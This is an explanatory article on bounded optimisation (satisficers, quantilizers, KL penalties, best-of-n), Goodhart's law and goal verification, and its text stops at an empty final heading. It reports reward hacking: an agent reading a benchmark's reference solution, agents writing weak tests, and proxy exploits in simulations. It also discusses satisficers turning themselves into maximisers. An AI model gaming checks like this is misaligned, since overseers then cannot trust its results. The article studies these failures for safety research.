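# Bounded optimisation, goal verification and safety guarantees across inputs

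## Goals, proxies and limits on optimisation

Bounded optimisation is an approach to AI safety that limits how strongly a system selects for its objective, or how far it may depart from behaviour that people already trust. It grew out of Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on agents that settle for a good enough option. AI safety researchers adopted the idea in the 2010s because they doubted that anyone could specify an objective safe enough to maximise. Two related areas of research address questions that these limits leave open: goal verification tries to establish what goal a system is pursuing, and work on safety guarantees tries to quantify how often the system will fail across the situations it may meet.

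### A robot arm with 75 options

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, gave a simulated robot arm tasks such as placing a red apple on a plate, in scenes where it may have to avoid obstacles or human hands. A neural network takes in the camera image and a written instruction and proposes up to 75 short movements. A verifier program runs each proposal through a physics simulator and scores it, giving equal weight to keeping to the safety constraints and making progress on the task. The arm carries out the highest-scoring movement for five control steps, then the cycle repeats. The plans are very short, but any agent that generates options and picks one by its score has the same structure.

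A policy is a rule that gives a probability, written π(a | s), to every action a that an agent might take in a situation s. In the arm example, the network alone is one policy, and the network with the verifier is another, because the verifier changes which movements the arm makes. The network alone serves here as the base policy, the distribution over actions that people trust and from which a bounded system may depart only to a limited degree. That trust is relative, because the base policy's safety record is known but not clean. Without the verifier, the arm broke a safety constraint in 10.3% of episodes.

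A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent acting on it prefers the action with the highest expected number. The arm's users would presumably assign a high number to an apple on a plate and a very low one to a crushed finger, and they would also have preferences about many cases in between. Nobody has written that function down, so the verifier's score serves as a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want. The agent's goal is whatever it uses to rank outcomes when choosing actions. For this arm, the goal and the proxy are the same, because programmers wrote the ranking into the selection step, where anyone can read it. The two may differ in a system that learned how to choose.

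Each input to the arm is a scene and an instruction, and the input distribution gives the probability of each input, in testing or in use. Khattar and colleagues tested 60 combinations of task and difficulty ten times each, but the probabilities would be different in a real kitchen.

They then deliberately added errors to the simulator that scores the movements, leaving the world in which the arm moves unchanged. In one version, they added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They rescored the chosen movements with the undamaged simulator. On a task of placing a frying pan, with noisy positions, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the damaged verifier's average score for the chosen movement from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score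 fell from 0.004 to just below zero. The arm almost never finished the task, although the rate of safe completion reached 100% with an accurate verifier. In a soda handover, safe completion fell from 50% to 10% with the same increase in candidates.

Khattar and colleagues chose these bad cases because they show the effect, and each figure comes from only ten episodes. Across all 60 combinations and all three kinds of error, going from one candidate to 75 still helped slightly, raising safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate verifier. The improvement in safety was smaller, with violations falling from 10.3% to 9.1%, when an accurate verifier would have reduced them to 4.5%.

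Examining individual decisions explains part of the shortfall. Khattar and colleagues tried a stricter rule, under which the arm could choose only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. On the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe choices still grew, from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, more movements scored well and passed the safety check but still broke a constraint, and no filter based on the verifier's predictions can remove those movements.

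### Goodhart's law

The frying pan case is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, applies the law to AI systems: the harder an agent optimises a proxy, the more the proxy's errors matter. This is partly because a plan's score is its true worth plus some error, so the plan with the top score out of many is partly good and partly lucky. If all the candidates were equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the winner among 5 would look better than it is by about 1.2 standard deviations of the error, and the winner among 75 by about 2.4. This effect only makes the chosen plan worse than expected, but strong selection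 becomes dangerous when it reaches options unlike any on which the proxy matched the real aim. Demski and Garrabrant point out that weak optimisation may give no warning of this danger, because the agent has not yet reached those options.

How much harm follows depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. When extreme errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than that of the real aim), higher scores among the top scorers go with worse outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out the range, from proxies that stay informative to proxies that drive the real aim to its minimum. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied the procedure that the robot arm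 uses, drawing several candidates and keeping the best scorer. They compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. As the number of candidates grows, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

People usually expect that optimising a proxy will improve results on the true goal at first and then worsen them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2023 by optimising against a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the "ground truth" in the study was itself a fixed reward model standing in for human labels. The curve is real, but nobody in the experiment asked people whether the outputs had got worse.

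Some recent evidence from language-model agents points the other way. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose 4 or 8 next actions at every turn of a computer task and a second, more capable model pick one. On its own, the smaller of their two proposing models passed 169 of 356 attempts. With eight candidates and the better of two selectors, it passed 207. They also had an AI judge check passing attempts for reward hacking, meaning passing the tests by a trick without solving the task. The judge flagged 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, and the rate was no higher with selection (0.7%) than without it (0.9%).

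This result is encouraging for modest amounts of selection by a competent judge. It does not easily extend to 75 candidates and a faulty scorer, and the check covered only shortcuts to a passing grade, not other kinds of harm. In one flagged attempt at an ambiguous task, the selector kept choosing actions that downloaded the benchmark's own repository and read the reference solution, because each action looked like progress on its own turn.

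### Why limit the optimisation itself

Khattar and colleagues tried to remedy this with a better score, refitting the weights on safety and progress. On the hardest group of human-safety tasks, with a simulator that responded too strongly, the new weights raised the number of episodes that ended safely from 34 to 43 of 50 under the same selection rule. But safe completion barely changed across the 57 cases held out of the fitting. With a simulator that responded too weakly, the new weights made both completion and safety worse.

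Limiting optimisation is a way to reduce the harm from a flawed proxy when nobody knows how to fix it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, offers the intuition that reward hacking takes more search to discover than the behaviour the designers wanted. An agent that optimises less hard should therefore find it less often, even where overseers could not have recognised the bad behaviour during training.

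An AI system whose utility function counts only money won on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses this example to argue for a different rule of choice, proposed by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under her rule, the system ranks the actions a human might plausibly take and picks one at random from the top few per cent. The hope is that, because people seldom crash markets, a system tied to a human-like base policy will seldom do so either, even if its utility function doesn't mention crashes. A system that follows this rule is called a quantilizer. Other versions of the idea accept any option above a threshold (satisficers) or penalise the system for straying from its base policy (KL penalties).

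The robot arm experiment is a small example of what limiting optimisation can gain and lose. Khattar and colleagues replaced the rule "take the top score" with a random choice weighted towards high scores. With a simulator that responded too weakly, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. When they made the choice much closer to uniform, most of the benefit of having a verifier disappeared. Shah and colleagues doubt that limiting the amount of optimisation will generally improve safety enough to justify such losses, and they add that developers have yet to try most such designs in frontier systems.

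### Two other meanings of "bounded"

A bounded optimiser, as the term is used here, has a limit in its rule of choice. For example, it might pick at random from the top tenth of its options, however much computing power it has. "Bounded" also often describes an agent that lacks the time or computing power to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Every real agent is bounded in that sense, including the robot arm, which considers only 75 movements but still takes the one with the best score. Scarce computing power does weaken the search and may keep an agent out of trouble for a while, but that protection lasts only until someone buys more hardware.

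Giving the utility function a maximum is not enough either, because it does not limit the effort a system puts into reaching that maximum. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The system can never be certain that a car is pink, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. It can always take another step to raise the probability, such as painting many more cars.

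### Three questions about one agent

A bound on optimisation limits only how hard an agent optimises. What the agent optimises for and whether it stays safe on untested inputs are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

The robot arm, as built, has a few lines of scoring code that show what it optimises for. If a network trained to pick movements that would have scored well replaces the explicit scoring step, two gaps arise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes the trained system's failure to fully satisfy its training objective from the fact that this objective was at best a proxy in the first place.

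Suppose that in every training scene the plate stood to the left of the apple. A network that ranks movements by whether the apple reaches the plate would earn about the same scores as one that ranks them by whether the apple moves left. The two rankings differ when the plate is on the right, and researchers call it goal misgeneralisation if a system then competently pursues the wrong aim. Choosing among the network's top-ranked movements by weighted lottery would make such a system move apples left slightly less reliably, but it would not reveal which ranking the network had learned.

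*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) formalises the overseers' position. People have a value function f over states of the world, and training gives the agent its own value function g. The overseers cannot guarantee that g equals f. They can only check that g meets some criterion of similarity to f, and in the paper's scenario they deploy the agent once it passes. The outcome then depends on whether the criterion covers the differences that matter.

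An agent with the right goal can still do damage on an unfamiliar input. Shah and colleagues call such cases mistakes and distinguish them from misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In their example, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. They consider severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misalignment, arguing that testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when nothing is trying to defeat them.

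Testing yields a failure rate for a particular mix of inputs. With 75 candidates and a simulator that responded too strongly, the robot arm violated a safety constraint in 9.5% of episodes across all 60 cases, but in 18% on the hardest group of human-safety tasks. Only the inputs differed, since the network, verifier and selection rule were the same. A household whose requests mostly resembled that group should expect a rate closer to 18%, and neither figure is very useful for predicting failures in a scene unlike any of the 60.

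## What a bound on optimisation guarantees

A threshold, a quantile and a penalty for leaving the base policy all limit optimisation, but they guarantee different things. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a toy case for comparing them by hand. A text generator has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a "hack" 2% of the time. The true acceptability of these answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward model, which serves as the proxy, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it also rewards a spurious feature that is strong in the hack.

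The proxy looks useful on ordinary answers because it ranks the good one above the mediocre one. But a maximiser would give the hack every time, reducing average acceptability from 0.74 under the base policy to 0.40.

### Satisficers

A satisficer may take any action a whose expected score on the proxy U reaches the threshold τ, that is, E[U | a] ≥ τ. With τ at 0.6, this rules out the mediocre answer but allows both the good answer and the hack. The rule doesn't limit how often the agent gives the hack, from never to always, so average acceptability could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

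Designers have to add a search procedure to get a definite choice. Shah and colleagues describe a satisficer as taking the first action that exceeds the threshold, so its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If the agent draws answers from the base policy until one passes, it gives the good answer 96% of the time and the hack 4%. If it starts from the highest-scoring answer and works down, it behaves exactly like a maximiser. A satisficer might also meet its threshold by building a maximiser.

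Recent work on language models uses thresholds more narrowly. The method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a minimum. The design was motivated by a small experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model generated 20 responses to each prompt, and the researchers scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 rated over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher as harmless, which suggested that raising the score further was often unnecessary. In the main test, the method met the harmlessness threshold and beat an earlier way of combining objectives by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answer at least as good.

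That result is good for usefulness, but the guarantee is weak. The threshold applies to the expected harmlessness score, so a few very harmful continuations can pass if the rest score well. The system also still maximises its main objective, limited only by a KL penalty.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) applies a safety-score threshold to a model's reasoning as the model produces it. The paper argues that maximising the score instead could make responses too conservative and spoil the reasoning. It acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of the safety scorer, though the method worked consistently with the two scorers the researchers tried.

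### Quantilizers

A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of its base policy chooses an action in four steps:

1. Take the base policy D, which gives each action a the probability D(a).
2. Rank the actions by their expected utility according to the proxy.
3. Go down the ranking until the actions passed make up a share q of the base policy's probability.
4. Draw one action from that top slice, in proportion to the base probabilities.

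Every action inside the slice has probability D(a)/q, and every action below it has probability zero. An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. With q = 0.1 in the toy case, the hack's probability rises from 2% to 20% and the good answer gets the other 80%, so the average acceptability is 0.80. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base policy might take.

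This construction also fixes the satisficer. An agent that samples from the base policy until an answer passes a threshold is a quantilizer, where q is the share of base answers that pass (51% in the toy case).

The safety property is that no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base policy. A bound on harm follows in one line. Let c(a) be the cost of an action that the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then, writing Q for the quantilizer's policy:

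E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = E_D[c]/q

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. MIRI gives the bound as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The method's main attraction is that the bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected any of the apples.

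Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base policy's actions is harmful. With q = 0.1, the chance that a quantilizer's action is harmful is at most one in 1,000. But an agent that makes 1,000 independent choices at that limit has about a 63% chance of doing harm at least once, compared with 9.5% for the base policy. A bound that seems acceptable for one decision may therefore be far too loose for a system that makes thousands a day.

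Quantilizing each step of a sequence separately weakens the bound. If a disaster takes three steps, each of which the base policy takes once in 1,000 times, the base policy completes it once in a billion attempts. Quantilizing each step at 0.1 could raise that to one in a million. Quantilizing once over whole plans would cap the increase at tenfold, but it requires a base policy over whole plans. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the rule to finite decision problems with many steps. This generalises the case of repeated games in which costs meet an independence assumption. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

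### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

Jessica Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal when the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base policy is at most some acceptable amount k. Of all the policies that keep the expected cost at or below k/q for every such cost function, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility according to the proxy.

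The argument is based on the worst case. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, all of the hidden cost might come from that action. The base policy's average cost could still be k, but the new policy's would be more than k/q. Any policy with the guarantee must therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. A policy gets the most utility within that cap by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. An action that the base policy never takes must have probability zero, because its cost could be unlimited without affecting the base policy's average.

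The proof does not show that the base policy is acceptable, so the designers must show this themselves. *Embedded Agency* asks where such trusted distributions would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. The post warns that the model might instead imitate someone who merely thinks of themselves as good or, among its rarer outputs, a deceptive AI. The multiplier of 1/q applies to the true rate of harmful outputs in the base policy, even if the designers believe that rate is lower.

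### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

The assumption that hidden costs are never negative matters more than it may seem to. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses what happens without it. In that paper, the true reward is U + I, where U is the explicit reward given to the agent and I is an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. The base policy comes from human demonstrations, and the paper assumes that I averages at least −k across them.

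If I can never exceed some ceiling c, the expected true reward of a quantilizer is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q

and quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. With c = 0 this reduces to Taylor's result. A higher ceiling weakens the guarantee quickly: at q = 0.1, every extra unit of possible hidden benefit takes nine units off it. The reason is that hidden benefits in some demonstrations can offset hidden losses in others, so a tolerable average may conceal much larger losses.

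Without a ceiling, the quantilizer loses its advantage. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on U, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from that half, and its expected hidden loss is 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number makes the expected loss as large as we like. Carey proves that if I has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits do not, either imitating or maximising gives a guarantee at least as good as any value of q in between.

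This problem is more serious for some tasks than others. Cleaning a kitchen probably produces few very large benefits that a proxy would miss. A person running a hospital or a government may do a great deal of good that the proxy doesn't record, and a quantilizer that filtered out those actions could do much worse than the bound on costs suggests.

Carey also considers a common alternative, in which a system picks the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, the base policy gives any single action a probability of zero, so the hidden cost of the chosen action is unbounded. The guarantee therefore requires randomising over a slice of the base policy.

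### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a maximiser could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills was meant to reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was meant to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, while the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely and collect points.

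The demonstrations were 901 human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy reward, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate that fraction. He compared the result with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy, using five random seeds for the quantilizers.

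In all three tasks the maximiser exploited the proxy and scored badly on the true reward. The car stayed up on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time.

Plain imitation was much harder to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q barely improved on imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract overstates these results by claiming that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

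The pattern does not match the theory either. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball has a ceiling on the implicit reward, so the guarantee applies only there, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. Carey points out that his networks learned only from samples of the base policy and only approximated the quantilizer's distribution. Small samples may have made this worse, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. The experiments support quantilizing as a way to avoid the worst exploits of a bad proxy, but they provide little evidence that it improves on copying people.

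### KL penalties

Developers of language models more often limit optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence. The divergence of a policy π from the base policy D is the average of log(π(y)/D(y)) over outputs y drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the objective at the core of many training methods. The system looks for the policy that maximises

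E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖D)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution makes each output's probability proportional to D(y)e^(r(y)/β). High-reward outputs become likelier, and the increase grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

Applying each rule to the three-answer example gives the following figures.

| Rule | Chance of the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
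| Base policy | 2% | 0.74 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.40 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0.6 | 0% to 100% | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

The quantilizer and the KL penalty look similar here because the hack is fairly common to begin with. They diverge when a harmful output is extremely rare. Suppose that the base policy produces some output once in a billion times and a new policy produces it 1% of the time, leaving the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. The KL divergence is

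0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

A policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy can still make a once-in-a-billion output ten million times more likely, raising its probability to 1%. A 0.1-quantilizer could make that output at most ten times more likely, or one in 100 million. The quantilizer's divergence from the base policy can be as high as ln 10, about 2.3 nats. A KL limit of that size would let the same output appear about 13% of the time.

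The difference arises because KL divergence is an average over outputs. A large change in the probability of one output adds little to the average if that output remains fairly uncommon. The penalty is therefore a poor way to rule out rare disasters, though it is a reasonable way to keep most of a model's behaviour intact, which is the main reason Beirami and colleagues give for wanting a small divergence.

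A KL limit of d nats guarantees that the probability of any event rises by at most √(d/2), by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. For 0.15 nats that is 27 percentage points. This bound adds a fixed amount to the base policy's risk, whereas the quantilizer's bound multiplies that risk, so a tiny risk stays small. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly bounds the gain in expected true reward by the square root of the KL divergence.

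If the reward has a known range R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make an output at most e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For a range of 1 and β = 0.1, that cap is about 22,000. Designers could in principle choose β to get a cap like a quantilizer's, but a tenfold cap with the same reward range would require β to be at least 0.43. The cap would also hold only if training found the optimal policy.

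### Best-of-n as a near relative of the quantilizer

The robot arm keeps the top scorer among n draws from the base policy. Language-model developers call this rule best-of-n, and it already limits each output's probability as a quantilizer does. An output can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Beirami and colleagues' exact formula for each output's probability implies the same limit. The expected hidden cost of best-of-10 is therefore at most ten times that of the base policy, just as for a 0.1-quantilizer.

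This guarantee is useless for the arm itself, because 75 times the network's own violation rate of 10.3% is far more than 100%. A multiplier is useful only when the base policy already fails much less often than one time in n.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that log(n) − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had often used for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy, is only an upper bound. For n = 10, the formula gives about 1.4 nats. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a wider family of divergences for best-of-n. At the extreme of this family, where the divergence depends only on the largest increase in probability, the bound is log n, which is equivalent to the n-fold cap.

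Under the same cap, best-of-n optimises the proxy slightly less than a true quantilizer does. If no single output is common, the best of ten draws scores higher on the proxy than a fresh output from the base policy about 91% of the time. A random pick from the top tenth does so 95% of the time, with the same tenfold limit on harm. The quantilizer's advantage follows from Taylor's optimality theorem, but identifying the top tenth accurately takes many more than ten draws.

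Several recent methods soften best-of-n further. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* analyses a version that draws n outputs and picks one at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked, much like the softer rule tried on the robot arm. Khalaf and colleagues propose drawing a random rather than fixed number of candidates, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They use this method to search for the "hacking threshold", the point beyond which more selection moves the output further from the base policy without increasing true reward.

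### The cost in performance

Shah and colleagues object that limiting the amount of optimisation would reduce performance too much, because it restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly. The n-fold cap limits rare brilliant answers as much as rare disastrous ones. If a model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer built on it finds one at most once in 100,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same objection about hard scientific problems, and adds that selection takes a lot of computing power. Picking the top tenth provides about 3.3 bits of selection and takes about ten draws, and each further bit doubles the number of draws. The post concludes that training a bigger model for longer is probably a better use of computing power. A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with agents that optimise without such a base policy,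 since they were never supposed to be safer than the generative models they sample from.

No published work seems to answer Shah and colleagues directly, but some results suggest that bounding optimisation may sacrifice only a modest amount of reward on ordinary tasks. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any policy can reach for a given KL divergence, and compares best-of-n and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, against that limit. Best-of-n came close to the limit, so a method with a strict cap on every output gave up very little reward for the same average departure from the base policy. Much of the benefit also comes with relatively few draws. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises best-of-n's maximum win rate against the base policy from 91% to 99%, but makes the bound on hidden costs ten times looser.

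Neither comparison covers problems where good answers are very rare, which is where the objection is strongest. Both measure success by the reward model or by rankings derived from it. If this proxy is wrong, some of the measured loss from limiting optimisation is not a loss in actual quality. In the toy case, the 0.5-quantilizer has an average acceptability of 0.88 and the maximiser 0.40, even though the maximiser has the higher proxy score.

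*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this point. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. An agent that ignored the proxy would do better. But an agent can beat today's level of performance if it stays close enough to a distribution of uninformed policies and optimises the proxy only weakly, provided that some of those policies are better than others. Under the model's assumptions, some limited amount of optimisation is therefore useful. The result gives no reason to expect that amount to be enough for a commercial product competing with less restricted ones.

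*Take Goodhart Seriously* takes the opposite view from Shah and colleagues. It argues that strong optimisation plausibly brings the proxy into conflict with the developer's real aims by default, and it calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. If that is right, the limit is worth the lost performance. The two positions differ mainly on how often strong optimisation of a realistic proxy goes badly wrong, and on whether better oversight could catch such failures.

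Another way to address the objection is to restrict some responses more than others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to best-of-n by lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses, whose high scores may be errors, while familiar responses compete on their scores as usual. The researchers prove that this improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting, which they say is not meant as a realistic model of language or reward modelling. A rare but excellent answer would presumably look unfamiliar too, so the method does not fully resolve the objection.

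Shah and colleagues prefer to limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. If an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, rewarding the final result may teach it to write weak tests that its code can easily pass. Under their scheme, the agent gets no credit for how its tests affect the later step, and a trusted overseer instead rewards tests that look useful. Weak tests earn little approval even if the overseer does not notice how the agent could exploit them. In experiments with language-model agents, this prevented some multi-step reward hacking. The scheme can also reduce performance, since a naive version could produce agents that cannot plan far ahead, and a powerful enough agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

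## Why a bounded optimiser can still be unsafe

The guarantees described so far hold whatever a system's goal is, and they compare its behaviour with that of a base policy. That makes them useful to designers who don't know what their proxy leaves out, but it also means that a system can satisfy a guarantee and still do serious harm. The argument has four premises:

1. A bound limits the strength of selection, not the content of the ranking.
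2. For some goals, a harmful option lies within the bound.
3. Small permitted risks add up over repeated use.
4. The bound is relative to a base policy that people have shown to be safe only on some inputs.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, evidence of a bound can't replace evidence about the goal. If premises 3 and 4 are true, a developer also needs to know how often the system will fail on the inputs it will actually receive. The bound alone therefore doesn't show whether a bounded optimiser is safe, though none of this implies that it will probably be unsafe.

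### The same bound with different goals

The text generator with three possible answers illustrates premise 1. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the answers by the flawed reward model has an average acceptability of 0.80. The average would be 0.90 if it ranked them by true acceptability, and 0.56 if it ranked the worst answer first. The base policy, the selection rule and the tenfold cap are identical in all three cases, so an overseer could not identify the ranking by inspecting them.

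A defender of bounding could accept this and reply that it doesn't matter, because the quantilizer's cap holds for every ranking, including one that an enemy designed. On this view, the bound is meant to make goal verification unnecessary.

The reply works if designers know the base policy's rate of harm and that rate is still tolerable when multiplied by 1/q and by the number of actions. Premises 3 and 4 are about whether those conditions hold. The reply is weaker for satisficers and KL penalties, because neither has such a cap on harm in its usual form.

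### Satisficers that become maximisers

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on risks from AI, describes one way a harmful option can fall within a bound. He imagines an agent that values paperclips linearly and accepts any plan with an expected yield of nine. The agent can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

Suppose some complicated plan would reach the threshold. The satisficer could work out the plan itself, or turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser find that plan or a better one. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so becoming a maximiser gives at least as many expected paperclips. If the agent can already modify itself, rewriting itself may also be easier than working out the plan. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers find very good rules against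 such rewrites, people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers.

Commenters asked why an agent that already expects to meet its threshold would bother to become a maximiser. One answer in the thread was that it wouldn't, but that staying a satisficer may not always be enough. The commenter BruceyB gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she may take nine, or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the nine to get ten, for an expected total of nine, so Sally can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

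Another commenter pointed out that an agent could avoid the rewrite by choosing its whole strategy before the toss, including a plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that in many situations such an agent behaves like a maximiser anyway. It still differs slightly from a maximiser, since it can use its old tie-breaking rule when several strategies meet the threshold.

A more basic objection was that Armstrong had left the agent's satisfaction out of its utility function. If the function gave 1 for an expected total between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise, the agent would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and he and the critic agreed that the rest of their disagreement was about words. As the pink car example showed, a ceiling on utility doesn't limit the effort an agent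 puts into reaching it.

The thread also discussed an obvious fix, which is to require that the agent never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. The agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because it would then never receive information that lowered its estimate.

Several commenters thought that a satisficer might build a separate maximiser instead of modifying itself, since a machine that gathers as much as possible is a simple way to get enough. That machine could carry on after the satisficer had stopped. A threshold on expected score also permits extreme gambles. With a threshold of nine, the paperclip agent could accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected yield is ten. However, one commenter suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, because the attempt would arouse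 opposition and modest requests would be more likely to succeed.

These examples establish premise 2 for satisficers, if the premise is read as a claim about what a threshold permits. They don't show that a satisficer will usually take the dangerous route, because the rule doesn't specify which acceptable option it picks. Armstrong expects the dangerous route because building a maximiser could be easier than doing the task directly. That is plausible when the task is very hard and the agent is good at writing software, but much less plausible for ordinary errands.

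In reply to this objection, MIRI argues that building a maximiser can be an excellent way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer rarely does things that its base policy would hardly ever do. In MIRI's example, designers ask a system to cure cancer but specify the goal badly, so the system could score well by making more people die of another disease first. A human-like base policy gives very little probability to that strategy or to handing the task to a maximiser.

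The answer holds if delegation is bizarre under the base policy. It probably would be for a policy modelled on doctors. Software engineers, however, write and run optimisation programs as part of their normal work, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour might build one fairly often. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, since staying close to ordinary behaviour offers less protection in those cases.

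### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

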